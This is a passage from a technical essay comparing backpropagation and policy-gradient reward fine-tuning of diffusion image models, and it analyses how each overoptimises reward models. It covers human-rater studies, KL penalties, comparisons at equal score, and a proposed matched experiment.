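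The task also limits how far the result applies to human preference. The reward already penalises collapse, which the LAION aesthetic predictor does not. ReDiF's result is evidence that a policy gradient can produce better pictures than truncated backpropagation on equal training data, but it provides little evidence about collapse.

### AlignProp's raters

People favoured backpropagation in the one study that asked them to choose between it and a policy gradient. Prabhudesai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pictures from AlignProp and from a rival method for the same prompt, and asked which had the better quality and which was more consistent with the text:

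| AlignProp against | Chose AlignProp for quality | Chose AlignProp for prompt match | Rival's HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion | 79.2% | 65.6% | 2.74 |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% | not given |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% | 2.87 |

They collected 500 responses for each task. Every percentage corresponds to a whole number of votes out of 500, so each comparison probably had 500 votes. With that many, chance would move a figure such as 82.4% by only about three points either way.

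However, AlignProp had reached a score of 3.30 on the training prompts, while DDPO had gained less than a quarter as much. The raters' choices suggest that DDPO's pictures had hardly changed from the untuned model's. Against AlignProp, DDPO's pictures won 17.6% of the quality votes and the untuned model's won 20.8%, a difference that could be chance. The study therefore compares a heavily tuned generator with one that policy-gradient training had barely begun to improve.

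AlignProp's higher score wasn't mostly reward hacking, since people preferred its pictures to those of the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by nearly four to one. Shen and colleagues' annotators, however, gave fewer top ratings to FLUX after ReFL or DRaFT-LV had tuned it on HPSv2.1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a much weaker starting point than FLUX, so tuning could improve its pictures more before the reward's flaws mattered. The raters in AlignProp's study also judged one prompt at a time, so they could have missed a generator that gave every prompt the same look.

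### How equal training can favour either method

ReDiF and AlignProp's study seem to contradict each other, but both could happen even if backpropagation and policy gradients passed through exactly the same generators. Suppose that the true quality of the pictures depends only on how far the reward score has risen, $s$, and follows

$$q(s) = 2s - s^2.$$

Quality improves until $s = 1$, returns to its starting level at $s = 2$ and falls below it after that. Let backpropagation raise $s$ by 1 per hour and the policy gradient by 0.1:

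| Hours of training | Backpropagation: score gain | Backpropagation: quality | Policy gradient: score gain | Policy gradient: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | −3.00 | 0.3 | 0.51 |

The two methods are identical by construction at any given score, so comparing them after equal training time reveals nothing about the gradient. Backpropagation would appear to make much better pictures after one hour, and policy-gradient fine-tuning would appear to do so after two. Comparing them after equal numbers of updates has the same problem.

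AlignProp's raters may have seen images comparable to those in the one-hour row. ReDiF's numbers could come from either side of the crossover, or from a real difference between the methods.

### A KL penalty on backpropagation

Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *VARD*, tested whether restraining backpropagation stops it from ruining pictures. Their method passes no gradient from the finished picture back along the chain. It uses a value network, which predicts the final score from a half-denoised latent, and works as follows:

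1. Generate whole denoising chains with the pretrained generator, and train the value network to predict each chain's final score from its intermediate latents.
2. At a given step, sample the next latent twice from the same starting point, once with the generator in training and once with the pretrained one.
3. Backpropagate through the value network to raise the predicted score of the trained generator's latent, while penalising its squared distance from the pretrained generator's latent.
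4. Keep updating the value network as the generator changes.

(The published objective has a sign slip. It is a loss to be minimised, but the distance enters with the same sign as the value, which would reward the generator for drifting away.)

On average, the squared distance in step 3 is the squared gap between the centres of the two bell curves plus a constant. The KL divergence is that squared gap divided by $2s_t^2$, where $s_t$ is the width of the curves. A distance penalty of strength $\eta$ is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty of strength $2\eta s_t^2$. Since $s_t$ shrinks toward the end of the chain, the KL penalty is weakest in the last steps, where the picture's fine texture forms.

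Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and ImageReward. They tested their method with and without the penalty, alongside ReFL and DRaFT-1. Every 50 updates they saved the generator and scored its images on HPSv2, which none of these runs trained on. As the training reward rose, the unpenalised methods often ended with much lower HPSv2 scores, especially when trained on the aesthetic predictor. The penalised version kept the highest HPSv2 scores, but its training reward was lower. In one example, after 500 updates, unpenalised backpropagation produced something close to a noisy texture that no longer showed the subject of the prompt.

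The most useful comparison is between VARD with and without its penalty, because only that term changes. It suggests that a drift penalty can keep the pictures from getting worse while training still uses a gradient. At a given reward, the penalised pictures also stayed closer to the pretrained model's, as measured by FID. This result is harder to interpret, because the penalty directly discourages moving away from the pretrained model and so was bound to improve that measure.

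Li and colleagues removed the grain that came from optimizing ImageReward by having the generator follow a small proxy instead of the reward model itself. VARD, by Dai and colleagues, also puts a learned network between the reward and the generator, but it still overfitted without its penalty. The choice of network may explain the difference. For these rewards, VARD's value network is a copy of the reward model with LoRA weights added, and it trains for only 8 updates before fine-tuning begins, so it probably inherits most of the reward model's irregularities.

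Dai and colleagues also list DDPO and PRDP, the regression method that Deng and colleagues proposed, in a table of HPSv2 scores on unseen prompts. Here HPSv2 was the training reward:

| Method | How it uses the reward | Training pictures | HPSv2 on unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 | | | 0.2695 |
| DDPO | policy gradient | 512,000 | 0.2474 |
| PRDP | regression on score differences | 512,000 | 0.3182 |
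| ReFL | backpropagation | 160,000 | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-1 | backpropagation | 160,000 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | backpropagation | 160,000 | 0.3536 |
| VARD without the penalty | backpropagation through a value network | 160,000 | 0.3575 |
| VARD | the same, with the penalty | 160,000 | 0.3589 |

Dai and colleagues copied the DDPO row from Deng and colleagues' large-scale run, in which DDPO failed to learn at all, although it had raised HPSv2 well on a small set of prompts. The row therefore doesn't show how policy gradients compare with backpropagation in general. Dai and colleagues also left DDPO and PRDP out of the cross-reward checks, so VARD doesn't test whether a policy gradient's pictures hold up better than backpropagation's under other rewards.

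The penalty didn't lower the HPSv2 score in this table. A stronger penalty did slow the rise of the other three rewards, so its main drawback is longer training. For policy gradients, Liang and colleagues found about the same amount of hacking with and without a KL penalty when scores were similar. The two findings may differ because of the penalties, the generators or a real difference between backpropagation and policy gradients. Nobody has tested the same penalty on both methods in a single experiment.

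### Equal scores

Shen and colleagues' FLUX experiment comes closest to an equal-score comparison with human judges. The policy-gradient method DanceGRPO nearly matched two backpropagation methods, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, on HPSv2.1, and its share of top human ratings fell between theirs. With 2,500 ratings per method, the margin of error on each share is at least 0.7 points, so DanceGRPO's images were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. The reward-model view predicts this result, but all three shares were below 5%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

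Methods within one family can differ by much more than that at the same score. To measure the effect of AdaScope, which trains only part of the denoising chain, Yan and colleagues recorded other measures at the moment each of four reinforcement-learning methods reached an aesthetic score of 7. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on animal prompts:

| Method | Hours to reach 7 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) |
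|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 21.4 | 0.581 |
| DPOK | 14.8 | 0.79 | 21.5 | 0.623 |
| D3PO | 19.7 | 0.89 | 21.7 | 0.620 |
| TDPO | 9.45 | −0.47 | 21.3 | 0.412 |
| DDPO with AdaScope | 5.16 | 1.03 | 21.7 | 0.672 |
| TDPO with AdaScope | 4.37 | 0.07 | 21.6 | 0.604 |

None of these methods differentiates the reward model, yet at the same aesthetic score, their ImageReward scores ranged from 0.97 for DDPO to −0.47 for TDPO, and TDPO had lost far more of its variety. A gap of that size between one backpropagation method and one policy-gradient method could therefore easily have a cause other than the reward gradient.

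The table is also evidence against a simple link between speed and damage. Of the four original methods, TDPO was the fastest and had the worst pictures by these measures, but AdaScope made all four faster and increased variety in every case. Which steps a method trains evidently matters more than how quickly it reaches a score.

### Equal KL

Some researchers compare optimisers at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which they use as a measure of how much each one has changed it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did so for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised text against the proxies. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

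In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Reinforcement learning took far more KL to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

The single-step example used earlier to compare the variance of the two estimators shows how large this effect can be for images. There, the true gradient $a$ has length 1, and a policy gradient averaged over 256 pictures adds random noise with a total variance of about 64. Suppose both methods make $n$ plain gradient updates of size $\eta$. On average, both move the centre of the bell curve by $\eta n$ in the direction of $a$, so both gain the same reward. The random parts of the policy gradient's updates point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to $64\,\eta^2 n$. The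 KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the whole move, which gives

$$\frac{\text{KL of the policy gradient}}{\text{KL of backpropagation}} = \frac{n^2 + 64\,n}{n^2} = 1 + \frac{64}{n}.$$

| Updates $n$ | Policy gradient's KL as a multiple of backpropagation's, for the same reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 |
| 10 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 |

Early in training, nearly all of the policy gradient's KL comes from random changes that don't affect the reward. A comparison at equal KL would then stop the policy gradient at a lower reward than backpropagation, and its images might well look less hacked for that reason alone. Over a long run the random changes average out, and the comparison becomes fairer. A real generator has fewer independent directions in which to change at random, so the KL ratio between the two methods should be smaller there.

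A KL comparison also requires a finite divergence for both methods. DRaFT and AlignProp use DDIM, in which each step leads to exactly one latent, so a step's KL divergence is infinite whenever the tuned and untuned networks produce different latents. An experimenter would have to measure both generators on a sampler that adds noise, which isn't the sampler used in backpropagation training.

### What researchers have chosen

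Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on GRPO for images, video, speech and other outputs. They argue for the method because it trains stably without a separate value network. Several popular rewards, such as GenEval's object checks, also aren't readily differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation can't use them.

These practical reasons don't show that GRPO's images are better at a given score. Liu and colleagues describe visual reward models as especially vulnerable to reward hacking, and their survey has separate parts on methods for reducing hacking and preserving variety. So many remedies wouldn't be needed if replacing the reward gradient with a policy gradient had solved the problem.

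The line between the families is also becoming less clear. Euphonium, one of the methods in the survey, scores the half-finished latents and adds the gradient of that score to the sampler's motion. The reward gradient therefore guides the sampling, but the generator is still updated with GRPO, which depends on the samples' scores. According to the survey, this made training on video converge 1.66 times faster.

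### A matched comparison

A test of the three views would have to vary the noise, the estimator and the clipping one at a time. Four versions of the same training run would do it:

| Version | Gradient estimator | Sampler | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pathwise | DDIM, no noise | none |
| B | pathwise | noisy | none |
| C | score-function, one update per batch | noisy | none |
| D | score-function, four updates per batch | noisy | as in DDPO |

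All four would start from the same generator and train LoRA weights of the same rank on the same reward and prompts. Comparing A with B would show what the sampling noise does. B and C differ only in whether they differentiate the reward, and C and D differ in clipping and in the reuse of each batch. (C needs no clipping, because with a single update per batch the probability ratios are all exactly 1.)

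B and C can also train the same denoising steps. For a fixed latent $x_K$, truncated backpropagation and a policy gradient restricted to the last $K$ steps both estimate how the average score of the resulting images changes with the weights used in those steps, so they have the same expected update. The final step is a problem for the policy gradient, which divides by the noise's standard deviation, because a sampler adds almost no noise there. The simplest solution is to leave that step untrained in both versions, while still letting backpropagation pass its gradient through the step.

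Since B and C have the same expected update, any difference between their pictures at the same score must come from noise in the gradient estimates. Repeating C with a much larger batch would test this. If C's pictures became more like B's as the batch grew, the noise in the policy gradient had been keeping C from exploiting reward-model flaws that B exploits with the exact gradient. If C's pictures stayed different, the two set-ups would still differ in some other way that needs matching.

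The experimenter should save each generator often and compare pictures at several fixed scores, including one beyond the point where the fastest version starts to fail, because a single score could miss a difference that appears late. The aesthetic predictor would test for collapse, and HPSv2 for distorted pictures. Each version would need several seeds, since ReDiF's results varied more between seeds than between some of its methods.

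People should judge the results, because reward models can share blind spots. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference between two versions takes about 800 votes by the usual statistical standard. Raters would also need to see grids of images made from different prompts and starting noise to notice whether a generator has lost variety. Computing Kim and Sim's sharpness measure on the same images would show whether backpropagation had moved them into steeper regions of the reward.

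To test whether a difference persists under a restraint, one would rerun all four versions with the same KL penalty on every trained step, at two or three strengths. Version A uses a deterministic sampler, so it would need a substitute for the KL penalty, such as the squared difference between the two networks' noise estimates. With enough training, B and C should approach the same penalised optimum. If a gap remained at equal scores and equal penalty strength, that would be strong evidence that the estimator matters. If the gap closed, that would suggest it came from the missing restraint.

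A smaller version of this comparison would have taken little compute even in 2023, because DRaFT could match the aesthetic score of DDPO's corrected run within minutes. Researchers could have saved DRaFT's generator at that score and shown people the animal images from both methods, which would have filled in the top row of the table of predictions.
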